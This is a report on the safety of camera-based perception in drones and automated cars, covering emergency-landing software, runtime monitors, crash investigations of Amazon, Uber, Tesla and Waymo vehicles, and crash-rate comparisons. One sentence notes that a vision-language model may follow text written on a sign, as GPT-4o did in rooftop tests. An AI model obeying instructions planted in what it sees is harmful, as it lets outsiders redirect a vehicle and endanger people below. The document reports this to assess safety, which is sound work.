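A car can brake to a stop if its cameras fail, but a drone that fails over a city still has to come down. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) examines the case of a 7 kg drone that carries defibrillators 120 m above the streets. If the drone fell from that height, it would hit the ground at about 175 km/h.

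How a drone should respond to a failure depends on what has failed. If it briefly loses an outside service, it hovers. If it permanently loses its radio link but can still navigate, it flies back to base. If it can no longer navigate but can still steer, it makes an emergency landing, using software that searches the camera images for safe ground. If it can't stay in the air, it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

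Guerin and colleagues rate landing on a busy road as the worst outcome, because even a drone descending by parachute can cause a crash that kills several people. A falling drone could also kill a pedestrian, but a parachute should reduce the harm to a slight injury. They conclude that landing software must always avoid roads, and may accept ground with people on it only if something reliably softens the impact.

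### How regulators score the risk on the ground

European rules let light drones fly without prior authorisation if they stay away from people, and treat the heaviest drones flown over crowds much like crewed aircraft. Most delivery drones fall in between, so their operators must carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by a group of aviation regulators.

The 2019 version of SORA gives each operation a ground risk class from 1 to 8, based on the drone's size, its energy on impact and how many people live below. The defibrillator drone scored 6. An operator can lower the score by choosing a route over few people, softening the impact or preparing an emergency plan, but none of these helped here. Any route through a city crosses busy roads, a parachute doesn't prevent a road accident, and the accident would happen before an emergency plan could take effect.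 (The plan only kept the score from rising to 7.)

SORA combines this score with the risk of a mid-air collision to set how much evidence of safety the operator must provide. It put the drone at level 5, near the top of the scale, and Guerin and colleagues expect the cost of meeting that level to be prohibitive. They propose that SORA give credit for emergency landing. To earn more than the minimum credit, an operator would have to test the software on public images and on video of the actual city, and add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a model's output can be trusted. The highest level of credit would also require an independent reviewer and tests in many kinds of light and weather.

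### From an aerial image to a landing site

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a system that follows these requirements. A segmentation network called MSDnet first labels every pixel as building, road, parked car, moving car, tree, low vegetation, person or background. The software then rules out every point within a safety margin of a road, car or building. The margin is 2 m, multiplied by 1.7 to allow for errors in the drone's estimated height and camera angle. Buildings are off limits because the system can't tell a roof from a wall.

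Tens of thousands of points may remain, so the software groups them into areas and picks a few sites from each. It ranks these by a hazard score,

$$H=\tfrac12 H_s+\tfrac12 H_d .$$

The surface term $H_s$ is the average score of the site's pixels. A pixel scores 0 for low vegetation, 1/3 for people, 2/3 for background and 1 for trees, because the ground under a tree can't be seen. The distance term $H_d$ falls from 1 when the nearest forbidden pixel is 2 m away to 0 when it is 6 m away.

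A lawn 6 m from the road with people covering a tenth of it would score 0.02, while an empty lawn 4 m from the road would score 0.25. The drone would choose the lower score and land among the people, which makes sense only if the parachute works. The later system's 2 m margin is also small for a drone under a parachute. A drone that opens its parachute at 50 m and sinks at 5 m/s would drift 30 m sideways in a light wind of 3 m/s. The 2021 proposal requires an allowance for this drift, but the later system's margin depends on the size of the drone.

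### The view from above

A drone's camera shows people from unfamiliar angles and at very different sizes. If the example camera points straight down, a person half a metre wide is about 4 pixels across from 120 m, 10 from 50 m and 100 from 5 m. If the camera is tilted, each pixel near the top of the image covers more ground than one near the bottom, so the software has to convert its safety margin into pixels separately for each horizontal strip.

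Labelled aerial images are scarce. Guerin and colleagues used 270 from UAVid, while ACDC has 4,006 street photographs. UAVid shows city scenes filmed from about 50 m with the camera tilted at 45 degrees. The 270 images came from only 27 videos, so many of them show nearly the same place. The defibrillator drone would fly at 120 m, where a person looks less than half as large as in UAVid.

Other collections cover different heights but are also small. *VisLanding* (2025) describes one called Semantic Drone, which has 400 public images of urban scenes taken from heights of 5 to 30 m. The paper's own method finds landing zones by estimating depth and surface slope from a single camera. The researchers trained it on images of fields and forests from WildUAV, which had no labels for safe ground, so they marked flat, obstacle-free areas in 1,329 images by hand. In a city, flatness is not enough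 to make a landing site safe, because an empty road is also flat.

Some newer systems add a vision-language model to judge what a place is used for. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026), segmentation first removes obviously unsafe ground, and the model then compares the remaining sites using the image and a list of nearby points of interest. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tests a similar model from many starting points across a city, where there is rarely one obvious landing site. The model's failures include landings on obstructed rooftops and highways. Such a model may also follow the text on a sign, as GPT-4o did in CHAI's rooftop tests.

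### Checking the site before landing

The monitor in the 2021 paper measures how much the network's answer varies. It relies on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but the monitor leaves it on and runs the same image ten times, so the scores differ slightly from run to run. If the road score of a pixel has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the monitor accepts the pixel only if

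$$\mu+3\sigma\le 0.125 .$$

The limit is one in eight, the score each of eight labels would get from a pure guess. A pixel with a mean of 0.05 passes if $\sigma$ is 0.01 but fails if it is 0.03. The same test applies to the labels for parked and moving cars.

Guerin and colleagues tried the monitor on two images and did not count the errors it caught or missed. MSDnet did reasonably well on an image from UAVid but clearly failed on one taken at sunset from a different height. In the sunset image, the monitor flagged much of the road that MSDnet had overlooked, though the researchers acknowledge that it still missed many regions containing roads.

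Their 2022 study does give error rates, from 70 UAVid images and altered copies of them. The most useful monitor turned out to be very simple. Because MSDnet needs about a minute for a full-size image, the software first shrinks the image from 3,840 to 1,024 pixels wide. The monitor then runs MSDnet again on each candidate site at full resolution, and rejects the site if a road, car or building appears. The published rates work out as follows for every 100 candidate sites:

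| Images | Unsafe, rejected | Unsafe, accepted | Safe, rejected | Safe, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29 | 7 | 7 | 57 |
| Artificial fog | 34 | 18 | 10 | 38 |
| Motion blur | 40 | 2 | 29 | 29 |

In unaltered images, 36% of all candidate sites were unsafe, compared with about 10% of those the monitor accepted. In fog, about a third of the accepted sites were still unsafe. These are not accident rates, because the drone goes to the best-ranked site that the monitor accepts, and a site counts as unsafe if even a corner of it touches a road.

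Adding repeated sampling to the high-resolution check made almost no difference to how many unsafe sites the monitor caught, possibly because MSDnet has only two layers with dropout. The monitor still caught 81.6% of unsafe sites in unaltered images, but the extra time per image rose from about 2 to 35 seconds.

A stricter version also rejected sites where the network's prediction was uncertain between a safe label and an unsafe one. It caught 89.6% of unsafe sites but rejected 18.7% of safe ones, up from 10.5%, and the drone's landing sites were slightly more dangerous on average. When a monitor rejects a good site, the drone must use a worse one, and if the monitor rejects every site, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

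### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Some runtime monitors check the model's confidence or sample its output repeatedly. Others check for unfamiliar input by comparing an image's brightness, or the activity it causes inside the network, with what was typical in training. A car's warning that its cameras have poor visibility is a simple check of this kind.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar images. A model can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and still get a familiar one wrong, and the boundary between the two kinds is unclear. In one of their examples, brightening a set of small photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. At those rates, a monitor that perfectly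 separated 1,000 brightened photographs from 1,000 originals, and rejected only the brightened ones, would catch 196 errors but miss 63 in the originals and discard 804 correct answers.

They tested such a perfect detector in 54 combinations of image collection and network. It should do best when the unfamiliar images show objects the model has no label for, because every answer the model gives about them is wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked versions of familiar ones. The percentages depend on how many images of each kind the test contains, but any monitor that accepts every familiar image will miss the model's errors on those images.

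A test on aircraft landings supports this argument, but also shows its limits. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images and found that it made an error in 20.2% of them. They compared three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft was within its intended approach path, one checked the image for unusual properties such as brightness, and one checked for unusual activity inside the detector. Their results imply these percentages:

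| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| Image properties | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| Activity inside the detector | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48.0 |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same number in both columns. The first two monitors were hardly better than that, and only the monitor of the detector's own activity did clearly better. Together, the three still missed half of the errors and rejected 31% of all images even though the detector had read them correctly.

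The results were very different when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of its internal activity caught only about 6% of those errors. The check of image properties caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. In the strongest artificial fog, the detector was right on 71% of images, but the check rejected 95%. Shutting a system down may be acceptable if such conditions are rare and a pilot can take over, but a drone making an emergency landing in fog has no such pilot and can't wait for the weather to clear.

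Scoring monitors by errors makes sense, but a crude check for strange images can still help when the images are too poor for the other monitor to work. Dario and colleagues recommend running the checks in sequence, starting with a check of the operating conditions. They conclude that current monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that developers must define a learned component's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in) and should collect training data that represent those conditions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance on monitoring covers the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal description of the scene. There are established methods for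 monitoring the input and output, but not the internal description. The paper proposes discarding an output if the internal features that the model normally relies on are missing, even if the image looks normal and the model is confident.

### What investigators have found in delivery-drone crashes

The clearest official finding on a delivery drone concerns a wrong altitude reading, not a misread camera image. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in Pendleton, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" for a loss of power in flight, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

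Accounts differ on why the reading was wrong. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that the update made the drones vulnerable to rain, so they shut down their motors as if they had landed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain that day. In Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs so that a faulty lidar reading can't cause an accident.

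In February 2025, an MK30 drone crashed during a flight test of its emergency-landing function. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. It then took off again without a command, began to swing and crashed. The operator reported no mechanical fault, and the NTSB's narrative doesn't make clear whether the MK30 had detected the cart.

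Two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Vision may have played a part, but investigators have not established this. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site, reproduces the factual report, which gives no probable cause and doesn't discuss the drones' sensors. The day was clear and calm. Amazon's crew had scanned for obstacles at 6:58 a.m., workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49, before the midday scan. Amazon responded with more inspections for cranes, which DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) considers a weak answer for a drone designed to avoid obstacles automatically.

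Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have hit overhead cables at least twice. In Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, Amazon says an MK30 clipped a thin cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, then made an automatic emergency landing. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* describes another MK30 that hit a cable a year later while taking off from a garden near Detroit and came down on a neighbour's garage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is investigating but has not announced a cause. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* covers a February 2026 crash into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, which also has no published official cause.

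Cables are hard to detect by camera. In the example camera's image, a cable 1 cm thick is one pixel wide from 10 m away, and a camera pointing down can't see a cable above the drone. UAVid has no label for cables or cranes, so they count as background, which the system Guerin and colleagues built accepts as a place to land. Amazon's software may handle cables and cranes differently.

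## Road investigations, recalls and crash rates

Investigators have published much more about crashes of automated cars than about crashes of delivery drones. In the United States, the NTSB works out why selected crashes happened, while NHTSA looks for defects across whole fleets. An NHTSA case usually starts as a preliminary evaluation, which may become an engineering analysis and end in a recall. A recall of driving software usually means an over-the-air update. If the problem continues, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the fix worked.

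These records cover real traffic, but they describe what a car did, and the reason is often unclear. A car that drives through a red light may have misread the light, or it may have read the light correctly but mispredicted what other vehicles would do or chosen a bad action for some other reason. Better vision would prevent the first kind of error but not the others.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

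The software got all of these steps wrong in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, KPBS (2019) reported. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, used radar, lidar and a camera, and had a safety driver behind the wheel. It was night, but the road was dry and lit by street lights, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

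The sensors detected Herzberg early. The times below come from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, two summaries of the NTSB's findings. The distances assume a steady 40 mph (64 km/h), roughly the car's speed shortly before the impact.

| Time before impact | Distance | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | Detected an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | 100 to 27 m | Changed the object's label several times |
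| 1.5 s | 27 m | Planned to steer around it as a stationary obstacle |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Warned the safety driver that the car was slowing down |

With the braking assumed in earlier examples, a car needs about 32 m to stop from 40 mph, so there was plenty of room when the sensors first detected her. But the software restarted its tracking each time the label changed, discarding her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. The software also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The wrong labels were harmful mainly because they disrupted the prediction of her path. Software that had labelled her "unknown object" throughout, but kept tracking her, might have predicted it correctly.

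Uber's developers had also disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically. Under the same assumptions, full braking from 1.2 s before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 27 mph. Instead, the car began to slow gradually. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

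Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 s before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). At 40 mph, that would have given the car about 72 m to stop, more than twice the distance it needed. This is Uber's own assessment, made when its engineers already knew what the software had to recognise.

### Teslas that drove through red lights

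In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints are that cars ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic.

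In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that a car did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or did not detect and display the right colour. Only a wrong colour on the display is direct evidence of a misreading, and NHTSA doesn't count those cases separately.

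At least some of the cars that crashed had apparently come to a complete stop first, which suggests that the software had read the light as red. It may then have misread the colour or responded to a green light for another lane, or the planner may have moved the car forward for a reason unrelated to the light.

Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. Random errors are unlikely to cluster like that, so a lasting feature of the junction, such as the position of its signals, probably contributed. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but doesn't say what Tesla changed. Knowing that might have revealed the cause.

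Other reports are just as ambiguous. Some Teslas tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite wrong-way signs, and others went straight from a turn-only lane. The software may have missed the signs and markings, or detected them and planned badly.

NHTSA is focusing on whether drivers have a reasonable chance to intervene. A driver whose car is waiting at a red light has little reason to expect it to move, and some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning. If the car pulls away at 2 m/s², it covers 4 m in two seconds, so it may already be past the stop line if the driver takes that long to react.

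The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation. Tesla had not commented when the case opened, but it updated the software that week, according to a Xinhua report that Sina reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A year later, UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026) mentioned the case but reported no outcome.

A petition reported by UA.News alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, citing three videos from social media. Unlike FSD in private cars, the robotaxis use an automated driving system. NHTSA must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to open an investigation. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the signs, or detected them and driven too fast anyway.

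### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded another investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis (EA26002). It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million.

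FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it introduced a runtime monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the images and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the monitor either didn't detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The defect NHTSA alleges is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, rather than the misreading that causes FSD to miss a vehicle.

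The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Tesla also says that its "direct photon counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know which cars had it or when they had received it. Using a sensor's raw readings could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it couldn't recover anything from parts of the sensor saturated by glare, and it wouldn't let cameras see through dense fog.

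In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title alone is not enough to settle the dispute over whether cars need radar.

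A later crash may have had similar causes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing a freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

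### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the preliminary evaluation that the incident prompted.

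When Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over this behaviour in December, it attributed the problem to a software change rather than a failure to recognise the bus's signals. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This rule had caused no such problem until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it forward to clear the path.

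On this account, the cars correctly stopped or slowed for the bus, but a wrong prediction then triggered a rule that should not have taken priority over the stop signals. A benchmark of school-bus recognition wouldn't have revealed the fault. A test of the old software wouldn't have revealed it either, because the rule caused trouble only when combined with the new predictions.

Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations linked to its cars passing school buses and said no collisions had resulted. It also argued that the sensors and software for avoiding people still worked while the cars passed the buses. This may have lowered the risk considerably, but children getting off a bus may step out suddenly because they expect traffic to stop.

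The violations continued after the update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one in Austin, Texas, on 25 March 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

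The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the cars always stop. Waymo's recall report mentions an early incident that Waymo found through its own monitoring and that led to no citation. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the robotaxi waited until the signals were off.

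### A remote agent who answered "No"

At least one violation after the recall involved human error. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but doesn't steer it, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

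These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not yet determined why. The assistant may have misread the scene, or the video may have been unclear or delayed.

The question shows that the car's software had detected a possible school bus, but with too little confidence to act on its own. Asking for help made the outcome worse, because the car would have obeyed the law by staying stopped. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and the only one that the NTSB identifies as driverless.

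Engineers can prevent a wrong answer from overriding strong evidence by requiring more than one confirmation before the car passes. The delay would matter little, since the car is already stopped.

### A child who ran into the road

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h).

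Waymo says its system detected the child and slowed the car, according to The Washington Times (2026). Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports the company's claim that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If those figures are right, the software detected the child before the car hit her, but nobody has published how soon after she became visible it did so.

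It is harder to say whether the car should have been going more slowly. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether it showed appropriate caution with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 m earlier. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so Santa Monica Next argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the Waymo was probably speeding moments before the crash.

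Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 might have prevented the crash. Under steady braking, the distance needed is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives $17^2-6^2=253$, while stopping from 15 mph gives only $15^2=225$. With the same reaction time and braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just short of where the Waymo hit the child. The margin is small and the speeds are rounded, so this doesn't prove that the crash was avoidable, but it does show how lower speeds, as well as better detection, can help protect pedestrians who step out from behind vehicles.

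### Police officers, closed lanes and sidewalks

Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 because a car could correctly read a police officer's hand signal but then stop obeying it. On 8 May, one of its cars stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to stop. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* give this account of the company's filing.

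The software needed to keep the instruction in memory until the officer withdrew it. Wang and colleagues had found that three production cars could store a speed limit or stop sign for at least a minute after it disappeared, but an officer's signal is harder to store because the officer can change it at any time. The car drives into traffic if the software deletes the signal too soon and blocks the junction if the software keeps it too long. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

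The recalls over road works contain a clearer admission of misreading. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo reports that six of its cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones. In the San Francisco area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the cause could be a planning error, a misreading or both.

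Waymo updated the cars in June to recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. But its vehicles were involved in another eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Around the same time, another Waymo briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass police setting up a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it filed a second closed-lane recall, although it had not finished a software fix.

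Floods exposed a related weakness in how the cars responded to a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall of cars that could slow for a flooded road but still enter it, which can happen when the planner responds to detected water only by slowing down.

None of these federal cases centres on a car driving onto a sidewalk. Cars may still mistake sidewalks for road, as the segmentation models often did in snow. If a car mounts an empty sidewalk and returns to the road without hitting anything, the incident may never appear in a crash database.

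### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

To tell whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, you have to compare its crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, with the human rate for similar driving. Individual incidents can't show this because they leave out the trips on which nothing went wrong.

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes Waymo must report to NHTSA with human crash data for the same areas and types of road. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians that caused a reported injury than the human benchmark. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), a category that includes many signal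 violations.

Pedestrian injuries are rare per mile, so a figure like a 92% reduction can be based on very few crashes. If robotaxis had 3 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, the reduction would be about 92%. The 95% confidence interval, accounting only for chance, would run from about 78% to 98%, so the improvement would be large even at the lower end.

Choosing the human benchmark is harder than counting the robotaxis' crashes. Human drivers don't report every minor injury, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Robotaxis also operate in different places and at different times than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues matched the areas and road types, which removes only some of this bias. Their employer has an interest in the result, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat much of the calculation.

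The study also covers driving only up to January 2025. Waymo introduced the software behind the school-bus recall in August, so the study can't show how safe that version was. Rivers mentions Waymo's newer claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, so the cars could still have a serious weakness in one situation.

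### A low crash rate with repeated violations

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still break the same traffic rule repeatedly, because most violations don't end in a crash. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and meets a stopped school bus every 20,000 miles, or 5,000 times. If its cars illegally pass 2% of those buses, they commit 100 violations. If one violation in 500 injures a child, the expected number of injuries is 0.2. The fleet's crash rate would hardly change even if its cars passed every bus.

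Waymo's school bus violations recurred but were also rare per mile. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. The 12 citations in the recall report fall within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles contained no stopped school bus, so the rate per encounter must have been much higher. There were also more violations than citations.

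Crash rates can also stay low because other parts of the car, or other drivers, compensate for a misreading. A car that misreads a red light may still detect cross-traffic and brake, and human drivers sometimes stop for a robotaxi that should have stopped for them. These safeguards make misreadings less dangerous, but they may fail together in fog or when another vehicle blocks the view.

Because cars in a fleet run identical software, a fault can also make all of them repeat the same error in the same circumstances, such as passing a school bus. Human errors usually don't spread from one driver to the next in this way. The Joppa junction and the seven Waymos in the construction zone are probably examples of such repeated errors. One correct update can fix every car at once, but the later school-bus and closed-lane incidents show that the first update doesn't always work.

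### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also claims that its cars are much safer with the software than without it. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal list such claims, including "10x safer" than a human-driven car and "85% less crashes". They argue that the comparisons behind these claims are misleading, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation.

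Tesla counted crashes in its own fleet that deployed an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. Suppose two groups of drivers each have 30 tow-away crashes per 100 million miles, 10 of which deploy an airbag. Comparing one group's 10 with the other's 30 would suggest that the first has 67% fewer crashes, even though the two are equally safe. Tesla could have used the available federal data on airbag deployments instead.

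The company also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and often lacks automatic emergency braking. A fairer comparison would use new cars of similar size and price, driven on similar roads.

Crash counts also depend on the time window. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the software was active at the time of the crash or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control six seconds before a crash to escape a situation that FSD had created, Tesla would not count it as an FSD crash. The 30-second window includes some crashes that FSD didn't cause, but it is less likely to leave out relevant ones.

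Tesla's figures also depend on data that each car sends to the company. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor connectivity or damage to a car's communication system can prevent it from capturing some events. A violent crash is more likely to damage that system, so the missing crashes may include some of the worst.

Even with these corrections, FSD's crash rate would reflect the software and a supervising driver together. A driver who brakes for a light the software has misread may prevent a crash that would otherwise count against the software. Waymo's rate is for cars with no one at the wheel, so comparing the two companies' figures directly would be misleading.

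### Gaps in the public record

NHTSA describes the reporting order, the Standing General Order, as an early-warning system for defects. It was not designed to produce crash rates, and manufacturers must report certain crashes but not how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. Near misses and most traffic violations don't have to be reported, so a car that runs a red light through an empty junction does not appear in this data unless someone complains. People are more likely to complain about errors that a driver can see, such as a car moving on red. If the software detected a pedestrian dangerously late but still in time to avoid a crash, this would probably go unreported.

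Missing details can make even a fatal crash hard to interpret. On 6 July 2025, 82-year-old Stephen Field was turning left at a junction in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, when a Tesla ran a stop sign, hit his car and killed him. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had reported the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" but redacted three fields of the report.

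Tesla has sold more than one driver-assistance system, and its basic Autopilot doesn't stop for stop signs. If basic Autopilot was active, the car could have driven through the junction without misreading anything. If FSD was active, it may have missed the sign, or detected it and failed to stop. The confirmation that a system was engaged doesn't show which of these happened.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about other redacted reports. Markey and Blumenthal say Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds these details as confidential business information. Tesla has also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in poor visibility, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

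Waymo's filings give more explanation, but it comes from the company whose software failed. The NTSB could check that explanation against vehicle data and video, as it did for Tempe, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report on the Austin school buses to take 12 to 24 months.

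## Safety cases and standards

A developer has to decide whether a car is safe enough to release, and no single kind of evidence settles that. A track test covers a few conditions, a simulation may be unrealistic, and a robustness certificate covers one image at a time. Developers therefore write a safety case, an argument that connects all their evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

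Suppose a developer claims that its car stops for red lights in one city. The developer divides this into smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the software finds each light, reads its colour, matches it to the right lane, and brakes in time. If a classifier gets 99% of colours right in a test, the result supports only the claim about colour, and only for conditions like those in the test images. If all the images show daylight, the developer must add night images or limit the claim to daytime.

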